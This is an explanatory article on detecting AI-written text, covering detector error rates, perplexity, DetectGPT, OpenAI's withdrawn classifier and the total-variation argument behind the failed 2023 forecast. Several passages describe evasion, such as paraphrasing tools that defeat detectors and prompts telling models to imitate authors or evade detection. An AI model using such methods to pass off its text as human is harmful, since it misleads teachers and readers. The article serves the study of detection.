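# Whether AI-generated text is easy to detect, and why the 2023 forecast of indistinguishable text failed

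## What it means to detect AI-written text

AI text detection means working out whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Teachers want to know whether students wrote their own essays, and readers of product reviews want to know whether customers wrote them. In 2023 many researchers, companies and commentators expected detection to become impossible as the models improved, but that had not happened by late 2026. Software and experienced readers identify most chatbot answers to ordinary requests, though they still miss a good deal of disguised or partly human text.

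Whether AI-generated text is easy to detect depends on who is checking, what text they are checking, and how many false accusations they are willing to make.

### How a language model writes

Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 30% for "cat", 20% for "ball", and tiny amounts for tens of thousands of others. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), describes several ways to pick the token. Always taking the most probable one gives repetitive prose. Drawing at random from the whole vocabulary eventually produces a token that makes no sense, because each odd token is very unlikely but there are so many of them that their probabilities add up. The popular methods reduce both problems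 by drawing at random from a shortlist of probable tokens.

The probabilities come from training, which has stages. In prediction training, or pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a story, it writes more of the story.

Everything after that is *post-training*, which turns the base model into a helpful assistant. Its usual parts are instruction tuning, which teaches the model to carry out requests; preference learning, which adjusts it towards answers that people judge better; and sometimes further tuning for a particular job (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*). A post-trained model can produce a whole story from a one-line request. It still writes one token at a time,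 but post-training has changed the probability of each token.

Prediction training rewards a model for matching its training text, most of which people wrote. Post-training rewards answers that people like, which may not sound like anything a person would have written. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared the two stages directly using Meta's Llama 3 models, which are published in both base and post-trained versions. The base versions used grammatical constructions at rates close to those of human writers, while the post-trained versions differed much more. Most of the AI text that a detector checks is post-trained output, because chatbots are post-trained models.

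### Three senses of "indistinguishable"

People who call AI text "indistinguishable from human writing" rarely say to whom. They might mean an ordinary reader, who seldom or never uses a language model for writing, or a practised reader, who often does and knows the style. They might also mean the best possible statistical test, which is the best procedure that could exist for guessing a text's origin, even if nobody has built it.

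People who often use language models for writing are much better at detecting AI text than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to read 60 articles, half written by journalists and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The four who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles, but also about half of the human ones, so they did little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, without training or feedback from the researchers. This group was small and not chosen at random. One reader who edits model output every day had scored almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more with a similar background. All four did about as well, which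 suggests that the skill depends more on experience than on rare talent.

Human writing and a model's writing are two probability distributions over texts. The total variation distance, a statistical measure of how much they differ, limits how well even the best possible test can tell them apart. Nobody can calculate this distance for real prose, but one working detector is enough to show that the distributions differ. Even if many detectors fail, that is only weak evidence that the distributions are the same, since another detector might succeed.

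A statistical test can use patterns that readers don't notice, so text can become harder for people to detect and easier for software at the same time. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is now obsolete. When GPT-2 drew each token from the 40 most probable, students who had practised on ten examples judged 64% of passages correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and a trained classifier judged 88% correctly. When GPT-2 drew from its whole vocabulary instead, the students' accuracy rose to 71% and the classifier's fell to 79%. Limiting the choice to 40 tokens had removed the strange words that people notice, but left far too many common words, an excess that people overlook and a classifier detects easily.

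Reinhart and colleagues quote a sentence by GPT-4o: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Most people would take this for a competent wrestling report. But it has two clauses built on an "-ing" verb ("leaning on his agility", "evading Show's heavy blows"), and they found that GPT-4o used such clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. Someone who edits model prose every day may well recognise the pattern, and a program can count the clauses.

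A single sentence with an "-ing" clause can't show whether a person or a model wrote it, because people use these clauses too, but a page can give much stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose people use them twice a page on average, the model uses them ten times, and the page in question has eight. If each use is independent of the others, the page is (10/2)^8 × e^−(10−2), or about 130, times as likely to come from the model as from a person. Real evidence is weaker because some human writers are fond of "-ing" clauses, but a real test can also count many features at once. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on 66 features, using passages of about 500 words. It misclassified 4.2% of the model passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as model-written.

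### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Those last two percentages measure different mistakes, and the balance between them is partly a matter of choice. Most detection software computes a *score* for each text, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like AI writing. Someone then has to pick a *threshold*, the score at which the detector flags a text as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists at the University of Chicago, give the standard definitions in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. With s for the score and τ for the threshold:

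- The *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags: Pr(s ≥ τ | human).
- The *false negative rate* is the share of AI texts that it fails to flag: Pr(s < τ | AI).

The table below shows how a hypothetical detector scores 100 human texts and 100 AI texts. The last two columns give the error rates with the threshold set at the bottom of each score band.

| Score | Human texts | AI texts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
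|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 1 | 80 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 13 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 14 | 5 | 20% | 2% |
| below 0.2 | 80 | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The same detector makes different errors depending on its threshold. At 0.5, it wrongly flags six human texts and misses seven AI texts. At 0.8, it wrongly flags only one human text but misses twenty AI texts. At 0.2, it misses only two AI texts but wrongly flags twenty human texts.

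The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. One common method is to choose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. In the table that is 0.5, where the gap is 93 − 6 = 87 points. This method counts a missed AI text and a false accusation as equally bad, which may suit a website removing junk reviews but will not suit a university deciding whether to discipline a student. Jabarian and Imas propose that the institution first set the highest false positive rate it can accept, say 0.5%, then adjust the threshold to meet that cap and see how much AI text the detector still catches.

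Researchers also use a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, usually *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented detector scored 100 texts of each kind, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The AI text scores higher in about 97% of them, counting a pair in the same band as half, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.97.

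Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses a fifth of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. For this reason, as Fraser and colleagues note, some papers instead report the share of AI texts caught at a fixed, low false positive rate.

A detector can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. The classifier that Ippolito and colleagues trained on GPT-2's shortlist text had an AUROC of 0.99 but labelled only 88% of passages correctly. It ranked the passages almost perfectly, but its threshold was set so that it labelled too many machine-written ones as human.

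A score of 0.9 does not generally mean a 90% chance that AI wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for Pangram, a commercial detector, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for extracts from novels. Many other thresholds would have done nearly as well, because Pangram separated human and AI texts so cleanly. Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all those examined.

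### Who is looking, and at what

The three main routes to detection are practised readers, trained detectors and watermarks. There are too few practised readers to check everything that a school system or a large website receives. Trained detectors are the usual alternative. In an article for a general audience, *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good way …*, the statistician Tewari (2025) compares them to spam filters: developers collect many examples of human and AI writing and train a classifier to separate them, without help from the company behind the model. Some detectors, with or without such training, measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Watermarks need the company's help because they are statistical patterns that it places in the model's word choices, and only the holder of a secret key can check for them.

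The texts vary at least as much as the methods. Some are *fully generated*, meaning that a user typed a request and kept the answer unchanged. Others are *disguised*, because the user asked the model to imitate a particular author or ran the answer through a tool that rewrites it to evade detectors. Many are *mixed*, with wording from both a person and a model.

Researchers have not agreed on where mixed text stops being "AI-generated". *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) collects definitions from the literature, one of which includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Read literally, that covers a machine translation of a Chekhov story. Jabarian and Imas point out that a model may write an entire text, rephrase a draft by someone working in a second language, or only correct the grammar, and that an institution may well want to treat these cases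 differently.

Some detectors now classify text into more than two categories. When a journalist at the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, tried Pangram on a short AI-generated text with manual edits, the result was "moderately AI assisted". Extra categories make error rates harder to calculate, because someone has to decide whether a verdict of "mixed" on a fully generated text counts as a detection or a miss.

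The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, and found that the kind of text matters a lot. One of them, Pangram, flagged none of 495 human-written passages and caught all 297 passages that current models had written from a short, plain request. When Epoch AI showed the same models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in that style, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 imitations. Most of the misses were in scientific writing, where Pangram missed a quarter of the imitations. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a catch would have lowered the overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

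Results can differ just as sharply when different detectors judge the same text. In the hardest round of the experiment by Russell and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-pro wrote 30 articles under instructions meant to defeat detection. By majority vote, the five practised readers caught all 30. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 14. One of the five readers, who had caught at least 26 of 30 in each of the first three rounds, caught none.

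The claim that AI text is easy to detect can be true for one combination of method and text and false for another, and writers who seem to contradict each other often have different combinations in mind. Tewari concludes that detectors are unlikely to gain a lasting advantage, while Jabarian and Imas had reported four months earlier that Pangram made almost no errors. Tewari was considering an arms race against people who try to evade detection, and institutions that would have to punish someone based on a score. Jabarian and Imas had mostly tested text that nobody had tried to disguise, although Pangram also stayed accurate against the one disguising tool they tried.

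## The 2023 forecast and the evidence behind it

In 2023 people often said both that AI detectors did not work and that they never would. Tests of the detectors on sale that year can show that they made too many mistakes, but the claim that every future detector will fail needs a reason why detection must stay hard or get harder.

### Who predicted what

The firmest prediction came from a University of Maryland group that included the computer scientist Soheil Feizi. In March 2023 the group announced a "theoretical impossibility result" in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that for a sufficiently good language model, "even the best-possible detector can only ...". The theorem concerns total variation distance, and it implies the forecast only if better models write more like people. The group later softened its summary, dropping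 the word "impossibility" from a revised abstract and offering "insights into the fundamental challenges of reliable detection".

Feizi put it more bluntly in an article on the website of TRAILS, an AI research institute based at Maryland, saying people should "get used to the fact that we won't be able to reliably tell" whether AI wrote, partly wrote or edited a document. Feizi also proposed that schools accept a false positive rate of no more than 0.01%, but called that impossible "at this point" and expected it to become even harder as models improved. To be 95% confident that a detector meets this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 human texts and get no false flags. Epoch AI's 2026 test of Pangram produced no false flags, but it used only 495 human texts.

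Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the claim in the title of an early July 2023 Language Log post, *It's impossible to detect LLM-created text* ("LLM" stands for large language model). The post itself was mostly about existing tools. Liberman cited the blogger Janelle Shane, who reported that some detectors had flagged her own writing as AI. She had also got AI text past them by asking the model to "elevate" it with literary language. Liberman expected an arms race, in which "the detectors have been losing badly from the beginning". The first commenter had seen only anecdotes about how well human editors could detect AI text and asked for better evidence. Nobody in the thread had any, and Russell and colleagues' experiment on practised readers came two years later.

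In a short post on September 19, 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "no reliable ways" to distinguish human from machine text and predicted, "I don't think the detectors are going to win this arms race." One commenter, Brad Templeton, disagreed because a school can recheck an old essay with newer software, so a student who cheats has to escape future detectors as well as current ones.

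Schneier's main evidence was OpenAI's recent advice to teachers. Under the question "Do AI detectors work?", OpenAI had answered "In short, no", and said that no tool, including its own, had proved reliable. Slashdot's headline was *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work*, and others were similar. But OpenAI had written that detectors "cannot yet" identify AI text accurately, which is a statement about 2023. In September 2026, in *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, OpenAI limited its answer to its own research, saying "not in our experience", and declined to comment on other developers' tools. It also made its claim about accuracy more absolute by dropping the "yet" and saying that detectors "cannot" identify AI text accurately.

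### Experiments with ordinary readers

Several years of experiments in which people failed to recognise machine text supported the 2023 forecast. *Language Model Behavior*, a research survey from March 2023, has a section headed "Model-generated text is difficult to distinguish from human-generated text".

The best-known result comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers took 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site Newser and had models of different sizes write matching articles of about 200 words. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Excluding answers of "I don't know", accuracy was 86% when the machine articles came from a deliberately bad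 model, 76% when they came from the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52% when they came from the largest. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. For the most convincing article, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were correct.

Accuracy at detecting generated text had fallen as the models grew, so it seemed natural to expect the decline to continue. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found a similar drop with stories, news articles and recipes. They recruited 780 people on a crowdwork site, who read five passages each. Those tested on the older GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and those tested on GPT-3 were right 49.9%. For stories alone, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%.

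Brief training did little to help. Clark and colleagues gave another 1,170 people either written advice, three practice passages with the answers explained, or three pairs of human and machine passages to compare. The practice passages worked best, but raised accuracy only to 55%. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested payment and feedback in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. Their 4,600 participants judged personal profiles like those people post to find work, a date or a guest for their spare room. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. It was 51.6% among people paid for correct answers and 51.2% among people told after each answer whether they were right.

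These readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, because they shared mistaken ideas about how machines write. Many readers in the study by Clark and colleagues looked at spelling and grammar, and one explained that AI "has terrible grammer", although GPT-3's grammar was good. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers took grammatical errors and long words as signs of a machine, but both were more common in the human profiles. Readers also took talk of family as a sign of a human, when it was no evidence either way. When the researchers picked out AI profiles that fitted these beliefs, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

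The profiles did contain evidence of whether AI had written them. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether profiles were repetitive or made no sense, without asking who had written them. They called 12.7% of the AI profiles repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. A simple rule that labelled a profile as AI if at least a third of its raters had found it repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8% of the time. That is far too low to be useful in practice, but it is more accurate than the people who were trying to spot AI. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that machine text had not become entirely indistinguishable from human text and that readers were relying on the wrong cues.

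The experiments were weaker evidence about chatbots than they seemed. OpenAI and Clark et al. had given GPT-3 three human-written examples and let it produce another text of the same kind, and Jakesch et al. had trained customised models to write profiles. Nobody had tested the default style of a post-trained assistant answering a plain request, which Reinhart et al. later found to be further from human writing than a base model's style. The participants were also ordinary readers, and before ChatGPT hardly anyone had read enough machine-generated text to be practised at recognising it.

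None of this ruled out detection by software, as OpenAI's researchers noted in 2020. They cited work by Ippolito and colleagues as a sign that programs might detect machine text better than people do.

### Perplexity and burstiness

The simplest automatic method measures how predictable a text is. It uses a language model to score existing text instead of writing new text, in three steps:

1. For each token in the text, the model computes the probability it would have given that token after everything before it.
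2. The detector takes the logarithm of each probability, averages them, and converts the average into *perplexity*: exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)), where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.
3. If the perplexity is below a threshold, the detector flags the text as AI-written.

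The reasoning is that a language model mostly picks tokens with high probability, so its text should have low perplexity, whereas people's word choices are less predictable. Early versions of GPTZero, which became popular with teachers in early 2023, also measured *burstiness*, the variation in perplexity from one sentence to the next. Burstiness tends to be lower in a model's text than in human writing, where a strange sentence may follow a plain one.

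But people also write predictable prose. In the invented example below, three writers each begin a sentence with "The results", and a model scores four of the later words.

| Writer | Words scored | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, in a lab report | "in the table below" | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot | "highlight the importance of" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.95 | 2.4 |
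| Student, in a diary | "went sideways after lunch" | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 | 40 |

For the lab report, the four probabilities multiply to 0.08, and the fourth root of 1/0.08 is about 1.9. A threshold of 5 correctly flags the chatbot's text and passes the diary, but it also flags the lab report. The student's wording is more predictable than the chatbot's, so any threshold low enough to pass the lab report would also miss the chatbot's text.

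A real detector averages over hundreds of words, so a few stock phrases have little effect on its score. But a lab report, a recipe or a legal notice can be predictable from start to finish. Checking burstiness as well makes such a text more likely to be flagged, because its evenness counts as a second sign of AI writing. People who write in a second language and keep to common words also risk being flagged. Anyone who quotes a famous document does too, because a model trained on many copies of the passage can predict nearly every word.

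The method also seemed to work less well as models grew. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline for a new method. On news articles, the average log probability separated human text from GPT-2's with an AUROC of 0.86, but the AUROC fell to 0.77 for GPT-NeoX, a model more than ten times as large.

### DetectGPT

Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford developed DetectGPT, which compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A model tends to produce wording that is more probable, by its own calculations, than nearby alternatives, so almost any small change makes the passage less probable. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so a small change to their writing may make it more or less probable. DetectGPT tests for this difference in three steps, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a paper on a faster successor, calls perturb, score and compare.

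First a separate model makes about 100 altered copies of the passage. In each copy it blanks out random two-word stretches, up to 15% of the words, and fills the gaps with something plausible. Next, the language model under suspicion computes the log probability of the original, log p(x), and of each altered copy, log p(x̃). Finally the detector calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

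divides it by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities, and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose a machine-written passage has a log probability of −200, and its altered copies average −212 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 12/4 = 3. A human-written passage might have a log probability of −260, with altered copies that average −261 and a standard deviation of 5, which gives a score of 1/5 = 0.2. The human passage gets a low score because altering it changed its log probability little on average.

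This partly solves the problem of the lab report. A dry subject makes both the original and the altered copies predictable, so much of its effect cancels out. Some of the risk remains, because replacing a word in a stock phrase such as "in the table below" nearly always makes the phrase less probable, as it would in machine text.

On news articles, DetectGPT raised the average AUROC across five models to 0.97, from 0.87 for the best earlier method of this type. For GPT-NeoX alone, it rose from 0.81 to 0.95. But DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. This seriously limited its practical use, because OpenAI did not let outsiders score text with ChatGPT, the model teachers were most worried about. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran AI passages through a paraphrasing program, the AUROC of this type of detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252. That is far below 0.5,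 so the detector usually rated the reworded AI text as more human than the human text.

Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless doubted the forecast. In the July 2023 conference version of their paper, they pointed out that DetectGPT still did well on the largest publicly available models. They took this to suggest that the gap between human and machine text might not shrink much as models grow, and suggested that post-training could further weaken the link between a model's size and how closely its text resembles human writing. Their results on model size were mixed. On encyclopedia passages, DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX, while on stories it fell only from 0.99 to 0.93.

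### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

The failure of OpenAI's own tool did the most to discredit detection. On January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the company released a free detector. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes it as a language model trained on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, with the AI texts coming from several developers' models.

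OpenAI published poor results from the start. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the AI texts and 9% of the human ones. AI texts were only about three times as likely as human texts to be flagged, so a flag was weak evidence. OpenAI called the tool "very unreliable" on texts below 1,000 characters and advised against using it on languages other than English. It also noted that no detector could determine whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had told reporters the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes".

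The Decoder reported further figures that help to explain what went wrong. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on its validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set. OpenAI's previous classifier had scored 0.95 and 0.43 on the same two sets, so it had done worse than guessing on the harder one. A validation set normally contains text of the same kind as the training data. The new classifier had evidently learned to separate human from AI writing of that kind, but much of that skill did not carry over to other text. This fault is common in trained classifiers and does not show that human and AI texts are the same. More varied training data can reduce it.

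On July 20, 2023, OpenAI took the classifier offline, citing its "low rate of accuracy". It added a note to the original announcement, which the press noticed some days later. Meanwhile, universities were widely using other detectors. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reports that Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checking, had run its AI detector on 65 million essays in three months.

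Many people took the withdrawal as proof that detection could not work, assuming that if the maker of ChatGPT couldn't recognise AI text, nobody could. In *Block Google's "Help Me Write"*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, someone asked for a way to flag AI-written posts. The first person to reply pasted in OpenAI's withdrawal notice, and another participant wrote, "Any strategy for detecting AI generated content will fail very quickly." OpenAI had been more careful in the January announcement, saying that nobody could reliably detect all AI text but that it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

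### The forecast after 2023

People went on making the forecast about newer models. Tewari repeated a version of it in December 2025, arguing that a detector has to be publicly available to be useful, and that anyone can then use it to practise evasion. In *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, the blogger Goedecke recalls first thinking of AI detection that "there's no way that could ever work", because models learn to write like the human text they train on. Goedecke still thinks that no detector can prove a text's origin, but came to accept that detectors could catch most users, because post-training pushes the leading chatbots towards a similar style.

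In spring 2025, a moderator of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, expected the forecast to come true soon. The moderator was confident that many new submissions were AI-written, and said they had become much harder to tell from human ones over the previous month or two. The moderators were still "pretty good" at it, but this moderator did not think they were many months away from "that breaking as well". The team had only a few minutes for each new user and relied on stylistic cues.

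Another participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect this. People and classifiers had done well in studies that tested chatbots from 2024, but OpenAI and Google seemed to have started improving their models' prose since then. The participant expected detection of the best models' writing to become "much more difficult" during 2025. The Maryland group had expected models to write more like humans as they became more capable, whereas this newer argument assumed only that companies would try to fix a style they had neglected.

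A year later, in March 2026, LessWrong announced that it would automatically reject posts by established members that scored too high on its AI detector, as it already did with newcomers' posts, and that it would lower the threshold for rejection. Comments under the announcement refer to Pangram. The moderators gave no error rates, so their decision is evidence of their trust in the detector but not of its accuracy. One moderator, who wanted AI passages set apart more sharply from the main text, expected to reconsider that view, perhaps "when LLM writing actually improves", but added, "I don't think we're there yet".

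## The argument that better models must become undetectable

The most rigorous case for the 2023 forecast came from Sadasivan and colleagues, who argued from probability theory instead of from the failures of particular detectors. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No detector can beat a limit set by the total variation distance between human and machine text.
2. As language models improve, that distance shrinks towards zero.
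3. The texts that people want to check will come from such models.
4. Therefore even the best possible detector will end up close to guessing.

Only the limit on detectors is a theorem. The other premises are predictions about what companies will build and how people will use it.

### What total variation distance measures

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. Imagine a website where every hotel review is one of four sentences, which people and a model write at different rates:

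| Review | People | Model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great location." | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| "Lovely staff." | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| "A bit noisy." | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| "Never again." | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The model praises the location or the staff in 85% of its reviews, and people do so in 60% of theirs. No other set of reviews has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.25. Half the sum of the differences gives the same answer: TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½(0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.25. The overlap is the total of the last column, 0.75, and subtracting it from 1 also gives 0.25.

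The best detector for this website flags the two kinds of praise. It catches 85% of the model's reviews but wrongly flags 60% of the human ones. Nobody can improve on that by reading more carefully, because the four sentences contain no further evidence. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the general rule that, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, no detector can have an average error below ½(1 − TV), which is 37.5% here.

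A detector could have zero error only if the distance were 1, meaning that the model could never produce a text a person might write. Ordinary prose doesn't meet that condition, so perfect detection is impossible. That is a much weaker claim than the forecast, because at a distance of 0.98 the best detector would misclassify only 1% of texts.

At any threshold, the share of AI texts caught can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. AUROC is the average share caught as the false positive rate runs from 0 to 1. Capping that share at the false positive rate plus TV, and at 1 where the sum would be larger, gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived:

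AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest accuracy on an equal mix | Most AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |

Even the best detector may fall short of the AUROC in the table. For the hotel reviews, the formula allows 0.72, but the best detector reaches only 0.65. It can't fall far short, though, because the best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2. So a distance near 0 means detection is close to guessing, and a distance near 1 means some nearly perfect detector exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

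The argument has a possible loophole because computers choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers. A short seed fully determines these numbers, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of the texts that true randomness would allow. In principle, a detector could check whether a text is one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues later showed that this gives no detector with a practical running time more than a negligible advantage.

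### The link to prediction training

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) and *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible* (Silva, 2026) both defend a more exact version of the claim that better models shrink the distance. This version starts from the quantity that prediction training reduces, the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human text on average.

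Loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which no model can remove. The other is the extra surprise that comes from the model's own errors, called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or D. An old result called Pinsker's inequality connects D to the distance:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, for example, the distance is at most 0.1 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Training lowers D, D limits the distance, and the distance limits every detector's AUROC. Silva writes that each of these facts is "individually uncontroversial" and that the conclusion is inescapable.

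Silva also gives a rate for the decline. Published estimates suggest that D falls as a power of the model's size, with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.34. Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, doubling the size of a model would lower the limit on a detector's advantage over guessing by between 2% and 11%. To halve the limit, a developer would need a model 59 times as large if the exponent is 0.34, and about 400 million times as large if it is 0.07.

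The length of the text causes a bigger problem. Researchers usually measure loss per token, but a teacher wants to check a whole essay, and the errors add up over its tokens. Suppose a model's extra surprise is 0.01 per token. Over 500 tokens, D is 5, and Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to 1.58. The distance can never exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. To guarantee a distance of 0.1 or less for the essay, the extra surprise would have to fall to 0.00004 per token. The true distance could become small before then, but the inequality wouldn't guarantee it.

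### Models trained to do something else

If models only imitate human text, it is reasonable to expect the distance between their text and human text to shrink as they improve. Base models use grammatical constructions at nearly human rates, and DetectGPT found the text of larger base models harder to recognise. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) reports that Sadasivan and colleagues estimated distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages by GPT-3 models, with smaller distances for the more capable models.

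Chatbots are not such models, because of their post-training, so better prediction no longer guarantees more human-sounding text. The usual way of choosing tokens also removes that guarantee. A model that picks each token from a shortlist gives zero probability to any text containing a token outside the list, and people write such texts all the time. D is then infinite, so Pinsker's inequality sets no limit on the distance, even if the model's predictions were perfect before the shortlist was applied.

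The theorem about detectors also gives a way to test this premise. The distance between AI and human text must be at least the share of AI texts a detector catches minus the share of human texts it flags. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier caught 95.8% of model passages and flagged 9.8% of human ones, so the distance was at least 0.86 for passages of about 500 words. These passages were longer than the ones behind the GPT-3 estimates, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, 0.86 is far from the near-zero distance the forecast requires, and it came from a simple classifier. Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test of plain requests imply a distance close to 1.

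How often a construction appears can help identify a model's text even when people use the construction too, as with "-ing" clauses. In the hotel example, people and the model wrote exactly the same four sentences, but in different proportions, so the distance was 0.25. Silva objects that style can't identify a model's text, because models learned their style from people. Silva lists human uses of a construction that many readers now associate with chatbots, including Yogi Berra's "It's not the heat. It's the humility," but the list doesn't show how often people use it.

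### What users and companies want

The argument also assumes that the texts worth checking will come from models that write like people. But most chatbot users want a clear answer, a tidy email or a passable essay, and companies compete to provide those. Writing that is clearer or more orderly than the user's own may please the user and still be easy to recognise. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* about people with moderate English who use a model to improve their writing. They noted that a good model for that job could have a "better (and different)" distribution of text than human writers do.

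People who disguise AI text have other aims, and in a revised 2023 abstract Sadasivan and colleagues said that their result also covered particular writing styles and paraphrased text. Mathematically it does, since the bound applies to any two distributions, including one student's essays and a model's imitations of them. But the bound doesn't show that the distance between them is small, and Pangram's results on Epoch AI's imitations imply a distance of about 0.9.

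Silva also offers a proof that processing a finished text can only make detection harder, but the underlying theorem covers a process applied to both human and machine texts. Someone trying to evade detection rewrites only the machine text. The rewriting may bring it closer to human writing or leave it with patterns typical of the rewriting tool, and only testing the particular tool can show which.

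A company could try to train a chatbot to write exactly like people, and if it succeeded, the 2023 argument's premises would hold for that chatbot. But the argument assumed that general progress would produce this result, when a company would have to pursue it deliberately.

### The reply that evidence accumulates

Chakraborty and colleagues, who were also at the University of Maryland, published their reply in April 2023. They accepted the theorem but objected that it concerns a single sample, while in practice a checker often has many. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Their proof shows how small differences add up:

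1. If the distance for one text is δ, some property is more common in machine texts by exactly that amount. Call its share p in human texts and p + δ in machine texts.
2. Take n independent texts from the same source and count how many have the property. On average, a person's texts will contain pn of them and a model's will contain (p + δ)n.
3. Flag the source as a machine if the count is above the midpoint, (p + δ/2)n.
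4. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, puts the chance of a human count landing above the midpoint at no more than exp(−nδ²/2). The same limit applies to a machine count landing below it.
5. This simple test therefore catches at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2) of machines and wrongly flags at most exp(−nδ²/2) of people. The distance between whole collections must be at least the difference:

TV for n texts ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2)

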